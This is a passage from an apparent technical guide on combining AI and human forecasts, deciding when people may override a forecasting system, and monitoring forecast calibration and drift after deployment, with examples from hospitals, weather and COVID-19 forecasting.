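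Stacking was unstable in very small samples, and the usual shortcut for leaving out observations worked poorly with fewer than five observations per parameter. A mixture also can't give an event a probability outside the range its members give. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best mixture of the two coin models is just the one that gives heads a probability of 0.6. Yao and colleagues would ideally build one larger model that includes all the candidates as special cases, but this can take a lot of work.

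Spreading the weight doesn't always improve the forecast. Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, had a language model write 250 programs for each of three tasks: predicting US counties' expected annual losses from hurricanes, inland floods and wildfires. Each task had 20 counties for fitting and ten for testing. Model averaging gave one program at least 99.8% of the weight, while stacking divided it between two or three. The held-out log scores were almost the same:

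| Task | Model averaging | Stacking |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland floods | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfires | −177.922 | −177.897 |

This version of stacking penalizes weights that are far from the model-averaging weights, which may have limited the gain. The identical flood scores also suggest that the two programs sharing the weight made nearly the same predictions. A user should check whether the models' predictions differ before treating a spread of weights as reassuring.

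### Adding a forecast from outside

The same idea works for any two forecasters with a record on the same questions, even if nobody can see how they reached their answers. Suppose a health department can get a market price, g, for each of its questions, and an AI forecaster gives a probability, f. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, derive the best way to combine them by Brier score. If y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, let

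d = f − g, the disagreement

e = g − y, the market's error

The department moves its forecast a fraction λ of the way from the market price to the AI forecast, which gives g + λd. The error is then e + λd. Writing E for the average over questions, the Brier score is

E[(e + λd)²] = E[e²] + 2λE[de] + λ²E[d²]

The term E[e²] is the market's own Brier score, and the other two form a parabola in λ. Its lowest point is at

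λ = −E[de] / E[d²]

and the improvement on the market there is

gain = E[de]² / E[d²]

E[de] is negative if the AI forecast tends to be higher than the market price when the price is too low, and lower when the price is too high. If the disagreements are unrelated to the market's errors, the best weight is zero.

Suppose E[d²] is 0.04 and E[de] is −0.008. The best weight is 0.008/0.04 = 0.2, so a market price of 70% and an AI forecast of 55% combine to give 67%. The gain is 0.000064/0.04 = 0.0016. Here is what other weights would do:

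| Weight on the AI forecast | Change in Brier score (negative is better) |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.0016 |
| 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +0.002 |
| 1 | +0.024 |

The AI forecaster alone is worse than the market by 0.024, but adding its forecast to the market's with a small weight improves on the market alone. Any weight between zero and twice the best weight helps. A plain average of the two forecasts therefore beats the market only if the best weight is above 0.25, and the AI forecaster alone beats the market only if the best weight is above 0.5.

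The department has to estimate the weight from n questions that have already resolved. If the market's Brier score is 0.10, the questions are independent, and large disagreements are no more common where the market is badly wrong, the standard error of the weight is roughly √[0.10/(0.04n)]. With 100 questions the standard error is 0.16, almost as large as the weight itself. Errors in the weight raise the Brier score by about 0.10/n on average, so with fewer than about 60 questions the department would do better to use the market price alone.

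### A weaker forecaster that helped

Tiwari and colleagues tested their formula on 4,974 resolved yes-or-no questions. Each question already had a forecast from a prediction market, a forecasting crowd or a group of standard statistical models. Four open-weight language models gave probabilities without searching the web or seeing the existing forecast. The researchers went through the questions in date order, setting the weights each time from questions that had already resolved.

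| Forecast | Brier score | Compared with the existing forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Existing forecast, recalibrated | 0.0757 | – |
| Best single language model | 0.0946 | 24.94% higher (worse) |
| Combination, same weights for every source | 0.0743 | 1.91% lower (better) |
| Combination, weights adjusted for each source | 0.0732 | 3.35% lower (better) |

The 95% interval for the last improvement is 1.80% to 4.90%. The researchers recalibrated the existing forecast before comparing, so the gain doesn't come merely from correcting its systematic over- or underconfidence. More flexible combination methods scored slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

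Adjusting the weights for each source is risky when a source has few resolved questions, so Tiwari and colleagues blend that source's own weights with the weights for all sources together. The source's own weights make up n/(n + 50) of the blend, where n is its number of resolved questions, so the two sets of weights count equally at 50 questions.

The benefit varied with the source of the existing forecast. The Brier score improved by 0.0048 for the crowd at the forecasting site INFER and by 0.0037 for the market Manifold, but by only 0.0004 for Polymarket, which could be due to chance. Across markets and crowds, the language models' combined weight averaged 0.20 in the quarter of questions with the least participation and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. Busy markets may already reflect most of what the models could add, though other differences between the questions could also explain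 the pattern.

When the language models saw the existing forecast before making their own, the benefit of combining the two fell by roughly half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072. The models' own Brier score improved from 0.102 to 0.098, so a user judging by accuracy alone would have preferred to show them the forecast. But the correlation between their forecasts and the existing ones rose from 0.60 to 0.84, so they had less new information to add. Forecasters should therefore commit to a probability before they see anyone else's, as members of the BARD teams did.

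All these forecasts were retrospective. The researchers used only questions dated at least 31 days after a model's training cutoff, but they can't rule out that some outcomes had leaked into the training data. On a separate set of 1,173 later questions, the improvement was 0.0023, with a 95% interval from −0.0004 to 0.0049, so it may have been zero. The models were also fairly old and had no access to news. The system built by Alur and colleagues does search the news, and combining its forecasts with market prices also improved on the prices alone, even though the prices were more accurate than the system. But that was a backtest too. A department should set its weights using forecasts it collected before the outcomes were known.

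### The broken leg

Weights based on past questions don't help with a fact that almost never comes up. In Paul Meehl's example, a formula gives a professor who has just broken a leg a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. Any sensible person would lower that estimate, but a formula fitted to past evenings is unlikely to include broken legs because they are so rare.

The case for overriding the formula is obvious here because the fact is certain and its effect is clear. Most facts that people cite are less reliable. Suppose a proportion r of such reports are true, and the chance of a cinema trip is 2% if the report is true and 90% if it is false. The probability is then

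r × 0.02 + (1 − r) × 0.90

If 80% of such reports are true, this is about 20%. If 40% are true, it is 55%.

Now suppose someone who hears the report simply changes the forecast from 90% to 5%. This improves the expected Brier score only if the true probability is closer to 5% than to 90%. The midpoint is 47.5%, so the change helps only if at least 48% of such reports are true. People who override the formula because of broken legs that usually turn out not to exist will therefore do worse than the formula, even if they are sometimes right when it is badly wrong.

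### Adjusting company forecasts

At supply-chain companies, software forecasts the sales of each product, then staff from departments such as marketing, sales and production routinely meet to change the figures they disagree with. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) studied more than 60,000 forecasts from four such companies. On average, the adjustments improved accuracy at three of them. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests that staff were too optimistic about sales.

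*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier paper on the same companies, reports that the retailer's staff changed 8% of forecasts for one group of products and 14% for another. Staff at the three manufacturers changed 61%, 63% and 92%. It is hard to believe that 92% of a food company's forecasts needed correcting for something exceptional, and *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) calls the use of adjustments excessive.

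The 2006 paper cites experiments in which people changed forecasts without any new information, apparently because they saw patterns in random variation. In one experiment, they kept doing so even though a display showed that the changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money. Adjustments based on reliable information about a particular event, such as a sales promotion, were likely to help.

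The combination formula also applies to sales forecasts, and it shows why small adjustments can do harm. Making an adjustment in full means setting λ to 1. If the adjustments are unrelated to the software's errors, E[de] is zero and the average squared error rises by E[d²]. For example, if the software's typical error is 100 units and staff make unrelated changes of typically 30 units, the typical error becomes √(100² + 30²), or about 104 units. This increase is small, but the company also pays for the time staff spend in the meeting. Large adjustments probably did better because people usually need a definite reason to make one.

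More recent evidence isn't much more encouraging. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved bias and accuracy for only slightly more than half of products.

Staff make some adjustments for reasons other than accuracy. Running out of a product may cost more than storing too much of it, which tempts them to raise the forecast instead of ordering extra stock. The 2006 paper also cites a study of a multinational in which 92% of forecasters thought office politics influenced their forecasts.

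### People working with AI

Experiments on people working with AI allow a stricter test, because some of them also measure how well the AI does alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. The same researchers, in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), have since covered experiments with generative AI. The effects are in standard deviations:

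| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 370 results from 106 experiments | 1,955 results from 420 papers |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 (171 results) |

So AI helped people, but on average either the people or the AI would have done better alone. In the 2024 analysis, the result depended on which was better to begin with. Combinations gained 0.46 when people were better than the AI and lost 0.54 when the AI was better. One study used the same AI accuracy and the same interface for different tasks:

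| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. When the AI forecasts better than the person, this arrangement leaves the final decision to the less accurate forecaster.

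The better of the two is a demanding standard, because a user may not know in advance which it will be, and because picking the higher of two noisy results makes the standard look somewhat better than it is. AI agents also did most of the work for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. But the two analyses found the same pattern in almost entirely different studies, so the pattern is unlikely to come from one generation of AI or from the agents' mistakes.

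In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other features of those experiments may explain this. Still, the finding fits the older research on formulas, in which people chose and measured the cues well but combined them badly. In a forecasting team, people could look for facts that the system lacks and leave the weighting to a calculation.

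### When to permit an override

An override gives the person's forecast a weight of 1. By the combination formula, overrides of a given type improve the Brier score only if their best weight is above 0.5. A department can therefore judge its overrides as it would judge an outside forecaster, provided it keeps the forecasts they replaced.

Before changing a forecast, the person should write down:

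1. the system's probability, and their own if they formed one before seeing it;
2. the specific fact that the system lacks, and its source;
3. the chance that the fact is true;
4. the probability of the event if it is true;
5. the new forecast, calculated from these figures.

If the person has nothing to write under the second item, they should leave the system's forecast unchanged. An AI forecaster may already have found the fact in its own research, so the person should check its notes to avoid counting the evidence twice.

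Suppose the system gives a 15% chance that a hospital will overflow next month. A manager hears that a neighbouring hospital may close its emergency department, and thinks that this is 70% likely to be true and would raise the chance of overflow to 60%. The new forecast is

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 15% = 46.5%

If the hospital opens an extra ward whenever the risk is above 30%, the override changes the decision, so a second person should review it. A change from 15% to 18% would not affect whether the ward opens, and the company data suggest that changes this small are often harmful, so the hospital can forbid them.

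After the outcomes are known, the hospital can calculate the best weight for each type of override. Here d is the person's forecast minus the system's, and e is the system's error. The figures are invented, with 40 overrides of each type:

| Type of override | E[d²] | E[de] | Best weight | Effect of overriding in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New fact, confirmed by a second source | 0.09 | −0.07 | 0.78 | Brier score better by 0.05 |
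| New fact, unconfirmed | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.33 | Worse by 0.03 |
| No new fact | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | Worse by 0.02 |

On this record, the hospital should fully accept overrides based on confirmed facts, move a third of the way toward those based on unconfirmed facts, and refuse the rest. These weights are uncertain because there are only 40 cases of each type. If the system's Brier score on these questions is 0.20, the standard errors for the first two weights are about 0.24. The overall weight for all 120 overrides is 0.5. Blending each weight with the overall one, as Tiwari and colleagues do for their sources, would bring the first two closer together, to 0.62 and 0.43.

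A new kind of fact, such as the first cases of an unknown virus, has no record of past overrides. The manager then has to estimate the third and fourth items, and should check whether the decision changes under less favourable estimates. The hospital can also take a cheap precaution without changing the forecast. If a 15% chance of overflow justifies calling in extra staff, the manager should call them in and leave the forecast at 15%, so that the hospital can later score the forecast separately from the decision.

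## Monitoring forecasts after the system is in use

A hospital sets its weights and override rules from past forecasts, so the weights and rules can go out of date along with the system. A system that passed every check before use can still get worse when conditions change, as the Leeds program did in new hospitals. The best evidence of how this happens comes from weather and epidemic forecasting, because forecasters in both fields publish thousands of forecasts and soon learn the outcomes.

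### Weather more extreme than the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, created the problem deliberately. They trained one version of FourCastNet, a neural network that learns from past weather, on all the data from 1979 to 2015. For another version, they removed every moment when air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This excluded roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above, because stronger storms have lower pressure. They then tested both versions on 20 Category 5 cyclones with pressures below 970 hectopascals.

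The full version forecast these storms fairly well, though it somewhat underestimated their strength. The restricted version's forecasts barely went below 980 hPa. When it started from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it forecast that the storm would weaken. A version with the same amount of data removed at random did about as well as the full one, so the missing storms caused the restricted version's errors.

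The restricted version was as accurate as the others on global weather and weaker cyclones, and its forecasts showed no sign of a problem. Someone monitoring its average score would have noticed nothing until the first Category 5 storm. Versions that had seen strong cyclones in other oceans did better, so the network can learn from similar events elsewhere. More encouragingly, *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes a rainfall generator that still produced storms as severe as those withheld from its training, though generating plausible storms is easier than forecasting a particular one.

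Researchers disagree about whether today's AI weather models fail on real records. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares several AI models with HRES, a leading physics-based model. In 2020 there were 162,751 cases in which the temperature at some place on land exceeded anything recorded there in that month from 1979 to 2017. Most of the AI models forecast temperature better than HRES overall, but HRES was better on these records at nearly all lead times. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken.

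In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) reply that the comparison was unfair. The AI models in it give a single figure, an estimate of the average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 20% chance of 42°C and an 80% chance of 36°C, that average is 37.2°C, and a forecast of 37.2°C looks like a failure if the temperature reaches 42°C. A single run of a physics model gives one possible outcome, which may be the extreme one.

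Scoring forecasts only on days when a record was broken also rewards any system that predicts records too often, a problem called the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and report the same ranking when they selected cases by the forecast instead of the outcome. Selecting cases this way doesn't remove the difference between a forecast that is an average and one that is a single possible outcome.

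Wessel and colleagues therefore compared full probability forecasts for 2022. Each system produces an ensemble, a set of 50 or more possible outcomes:

| Record heat | Physics ensemble | Physics ensemble, statistically corrected | WeatherGen (AI) | WeatherNext 2 (AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in Brier score on the physics ensemble, three days ahead | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Records hotter than every outcome in the ensemble | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |

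The result depends on which data are treated as the truth. Two standard reconstructions of the weather contained 622,799 and 795,818 heat records for that year, but only 317,268 records appeared in both. When the smaller set was used, the AI models lost most of their advantage, and the physics ensemble was better at some hours. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the AI models were again better, by 7% to 19%.

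In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) studied 2020, the main year in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. They converted every model's single-value forecasts into probabilities in the same way and found that AI models were more informative about extremes in most settings. This makes the case against AI on record heat much weaker than it looked in April, though Wessel and colleagues cover only one year and don't rule out failures further beyond the training data.

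Results for cyclones are more mixed. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that WeatherNext 2 gave better location probabilities than the physics ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. But its forecasts of peak winds were too weak, so a good score for location can hide a dangerous error in strength.

Human forecasters who saw the models' output did especially well on Hurricane Melissa, which hit Jamaica in October 2025 as a Category 5 storm. Reinhart reports in *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* that the US National Hurricane Center predicted a Category 4 hurricane there five days ahead, when Melissa was still a weak tropical storm. Up to four days ahead, the Center's wind speed forecasts had smaller errors than those of every model it used. This is only one storm, but a model with little relevant training data would be most likely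 to fail on storms of this kind.

### Epidemics that change direction

Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, tested people against models during the second wave. Over 21 weeks, from October 2020 to March 2021, 32 people submitted forecasts, with a median of six people for each quantity. The researchers compared the crowd's average with two of their own models and with an ensemble, the median of about five models from other teams. They used a score that penalises both wide ranges and misses, shown here relative to the ensemble for forecasts two weeks ahead (lower is better):

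| | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of other teams' models | 1 | 1 |
| Human crowd | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| Model that extends the current rate of spread | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| Model that predicts deaths from earlier cases | – | 1.22 |

Every method overshot when cases in Germany stopped rising in November, and the model that extended the current rate of spread overshot most. The crowd adapted fastest and the ensemble slowest. People in the crowd may have known about the partial lockdown announced on 2 November and the stricter testing rules that followed, information that was not in the case counts. The crowd also adapted fastest in Poland.

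For deaths, however, the ensemble captured or even anticipated Poland's December peak, while the crowd did not. Deaths follow cases after a delay, which models can calculate and people seem to judge poorly. So people predict a turn better than models when its cause is in the news, and worse when its cause is already in the data.

The crowd was also overconfident about cases. Its 90% intervals contained the true number 55% of the time two weeks ahead and 38% four weeks ahead. The study was small, and most participants dropped out after one submission. In a follow-up from summer 2021, *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, people did about as well as an ensemble of models on both cases and deaths, although the result was sensitive to details of the scoring.

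Ensembles are a safe default over a longer period. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) assessed forecasts of deaths from 28 models over 79 weeks, covering the United States and 54 of its states and territories. The models varied greatly in accuracy, and the ensemble outperformed every model that contributed to it. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* covered ten weeks and 13 teams. Its ensembles had good coverage but did not clearly beat every single model. An ensemble can still be slow to respond at a turning point if most of its members extend the same trend.

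### Keeping a log and a baseline

Monitoring starts with a record that nobody can change after the outcome is known. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected the US forecasts, is a good example. According to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*, by May 2022 it had stored more than 92 million predictions from 110 models as teams submitted them. For each forecast, a health department should log:

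- the date and the version of the system;
- the full set of probabilities or intervals, before any override;
- the data source that will settle the outcome, and the date on which its figure counts as final.

The last item matters because some reports arrive late and two reputable sources can disagree as much as the two sets of heat records did.

The department also needs a simple baseline. For weekly admissions, this could be last week's number, with a range based on past weekly changes. Without a baseline, nobody can tell a worse system from a harder year. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season*, define skill as

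skill = 100% × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The National Hurricane Center's baseline for wind speed uses only the storm's recent behaviour and the way past storms developed. In the Atlantic in 2025, the center's errors at 60 to 120 hours were 40% to 50% above their five-year averages. The baseline's errors were up to 90% above their own five-year averages, because an unusual share of the storms strengthened rapidly. The center's skill, the percentage by which its error is below the baseline's, therefore stayed near its record high. In an invented example, if the center's error rises from 12 to 18 knots while the baseline's rises from 20 to 36, skill improves from 40% to 50%. An alarm based on error alone would have gone off in 2025, when the forecasts were unusually valuable.

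Cangialosi and colleagues warn that their baselines are less useful for judging a single storm. The department should also avoid scoring only surges picked out afterwards, because of the forecaster's dilemma. Instead, it can fix a threshold in advance, such as 200 admissions, and each week score the stated probability of exceeding it.

### Testing calibration every week

Suppose the department wants to know whether its 90% intervals still miss only 10% of the time. An ordinary significance test has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the department runs it once, at a time fixed in advance. Repeating the test as the record grows raises that chance. With evenly spaced tests, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five tests, 25% after 20 and 37% after 100, and it approaches 100% if the testing continues indefinitely.

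Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, avoid this by using e-values, which work like the winnings from a series of bets against the forecaster. The department starts with 1. Each week it bets that the true miss rate is, say, 30% instead of 10%, and multiplies its total by

0.3 / 0.1 = 3 after a miss

0.7 / 0.9 = 0.78 after a hit

If the intervals really miss 10% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78 = 1, so the bet is fair. Someone who makes only fair bets and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning 1 into 20. The department can therefore check the total every week and raise the alarm if it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. Four misses in nine weeks bring the total to 23, which is enough to raise the alarm.

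If the true miss rate is 30%, the logarithm of the total grows on average by 0.154 a week, which is the KL divergence between miss rates of 30% and 10%. The total then takes about 20 weeks to reach 20. Influpaint's live 90% intervals missed 47% of the time in 2024–25. A series of next-week forecasts with that miss rate would typically trigger the alarm in about eight weeks.

Arnold and colleagues test the whole forecast distribution instead of one interval. For an ensemble, they use the outcome's rank among the members, since every rank should be equally common if the forecasts are calibrated. They base the bet for each new rank on the pattern of earlier ranks, so users don't have to guess the type of error in advance. In simulations, the test detected faults about as well as methods that allow the data to be tested only once.

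Forecasts several weeks ahead need a stricter limit because they overlap, and one surprise can spoil several of them. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) gives the limit for forecasts k steps ahead as

2.718 × ln(k) / 0.05

For forecasts four weeks ahead, this is 75 instead of 20. The paper also notes that e-values don't identify the type of error, but a chart of them over time shows which periods to examine.

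A long run of well-calibrated forecasts can delay the alarm. After 50 weeks of such forecasts, the total in the interval example would typically be about 0.003. If the miss rate then rose to 30%, the alarm would take about 57 weeks instead of 20. Restarting the total at 1 every season avoids most of this delay, but the 5% limit on false alarms then applies to each season separately.

### Correcting the intervals automatically

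Conformal prediction uses past errors to set forecast intervals. If 90% of past forecasts were within 41 admissions of the actual number, the next 90% interval is the forecast plus or minus 41. This works when new errors resemble old ones, but it can fail after conditions change.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, let the intervals respond to their own misses. With a target miss rate of 10% and a step of 0.05, the algorithm is:

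1. Start with a working error rate of 0.10.
2. Find the distance that this share of past errors exceeded, and use it on each side of the forecast.
3. When the outcome is known, set the miss indicator to 1 if it fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside.
4. Update the working rate, add the new error to the record and return to step 2:

new rate = old rate + 0.05 × (0.10 − miss)

One miss lowers the rate from 0.10 to 0.055, which widens the next interval. Each hit raises the rate by 0.005, so nine hits cancel one miss. Here is what happens at the start of a surge, if past errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 25 (the table leaves out the effect of adding new errors to the record):

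| Week | Working rate | Interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | ± 41 | Miss |
| 2 | 0.055 | ± 48 | Miss |
| 3 | 0.010 | ± 64 | Miss |
| 4 | −0.035 | Any number | Hit |
| 5 | −0.030 | Any number | Hit |

Once the rate is below zero, the interval includes every possible number and can't miss. The rate therefore never falls below −0.045, which limits the number of misses in T weeks:

misses ≤ 0.1 × T + 2.9

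A year of weekly forecasts will have at most eight misses, compared with a target of about five. This limit holds no matter how the world changes or how bad the underlying forecasts are. As the number of forecasts, T, grows, the miss rate converges to 10%.

But the guarantee covers only the long-run average, and *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes it as weaker than the usual conformal guarantee. It doesn't apply to any particular week, and the misses may all come during surges, when the hospital most needs the interval. It also doesn't ensure that the intervals have a useful width. Nine intervals that include every number, followed by one that includes none, have exactly 90% coverage. In the table, the rate stays below zero for seven weeks, and the interval gives the hospital no information during that time.

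A smaller step makes the intervals steadier but slower to react. With a step of 0.01, the limit for a year rises from eight misses to 16. Gibbs and Candès's follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), proposes running several step sizes together and giving more weight to those that have worked well recently.

Later work by Angelopoulos and colleagues adjusts the width itself, for example by adding 9 admissions to each side after a miss and removing 1 after a hit. This keeps the interval finite, but it may take longer to catch up with a large surge. Another version shrinks the step over time, so the intervals settle if conditions are stable. None of these methods improves the central forecast.

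### Where monitoring comes too late

All these methods depend on observed outcomes, so they are of little use when outcomes take years to arrive. An alarm that needs 20 scored forecasts takes 20 years if the system makes one forecast a year. A planner using a system to decide how many hospital beds to build for 2040 has to commit the money before knowing how many will be needed. The planner can score the same system's forecasts of next year's population and admissions, but accuracy over one year is weak evidence of accuracy over fourteen years.

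Forecasts of rare disasters are even harder to check. Suppose a model gives a dam a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year, when the true chance is 1 in 100. Even at the true rate, the dam has a 74% chance of lasting 30 years, so 30 years without a failure are only weak evidence for the model. Pooling records from 1,000 similar dams helps, because the model predicts about one failure a year and about ten will occur. But nobody can pool records this way for a new kind of virus.

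Acting on a forecast can also change the outcome. If a hospital opens a ward because the system predicts an overflow, and no overflow follows, the forecast looks wrong even if the ward prevented it. Cramer and colleagues describe a similar feedback loop in epidemics, where forecasts may influence policy and behaviour. The hospital can partly avoid this problem by scoring the forecast of admissions, because an extra ward affects admissions much less than overflow.

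### When to fall back on a simpler forecast

Zhang and colleagues recommend running physics-based and AI weather models in parallel. A health department can do the same with its baseline at almost no cost, so that a replacement with a known record is always ready. It should write the rule for switching in advance. Here is a possible rule for weekly forecasts, with limits that each department would have to adjust:

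| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| An input is outside the range of the training data, or its definition has changed | Use the baseline with a wider range, and ask a person to review it |
| The e-value for missed intervals reaches its limit | Keep the central forecast, set the interval from recent errors and look for the cause |
| The system scores worse than the baseline over the last 8 forecasts | Average the two |
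| It scores worse over the last 16 | Use the baseline alone |
| After a switch, it beats the baseline over 8 new forecasts | Return to the system |

Eight forecasts are too few to prove that the system has got worse. But switching by mistake does little harm if the system and its replacement are about equally good, and a much better system will rarely do worse over eight forecasts. After a switch, the department should keep running the system and logging its forecasts so that it can tell when to switch back.

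A baseline mainly protects against very large errors. In Germany in November 2020, repeating last week's case count would have overshot less than extending exponential growth, but in October it would have been too low. The baseline would also have helped with the cyclones in Sun and colleagues' experiment once a storm was stronger than any in the training data. The restricted network forecast that such a storm would weaken, so as long as the storm kept strengthening, a forecast of unchanged strength would have been closer to the truth.

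The rule would not have caught the same storms a day or two earlier, when they were still weak and every input looked normal. At that stage, the warning has to come from a system that doesn't depend on the same training data, or from a forecaster who knows how such storms develop.
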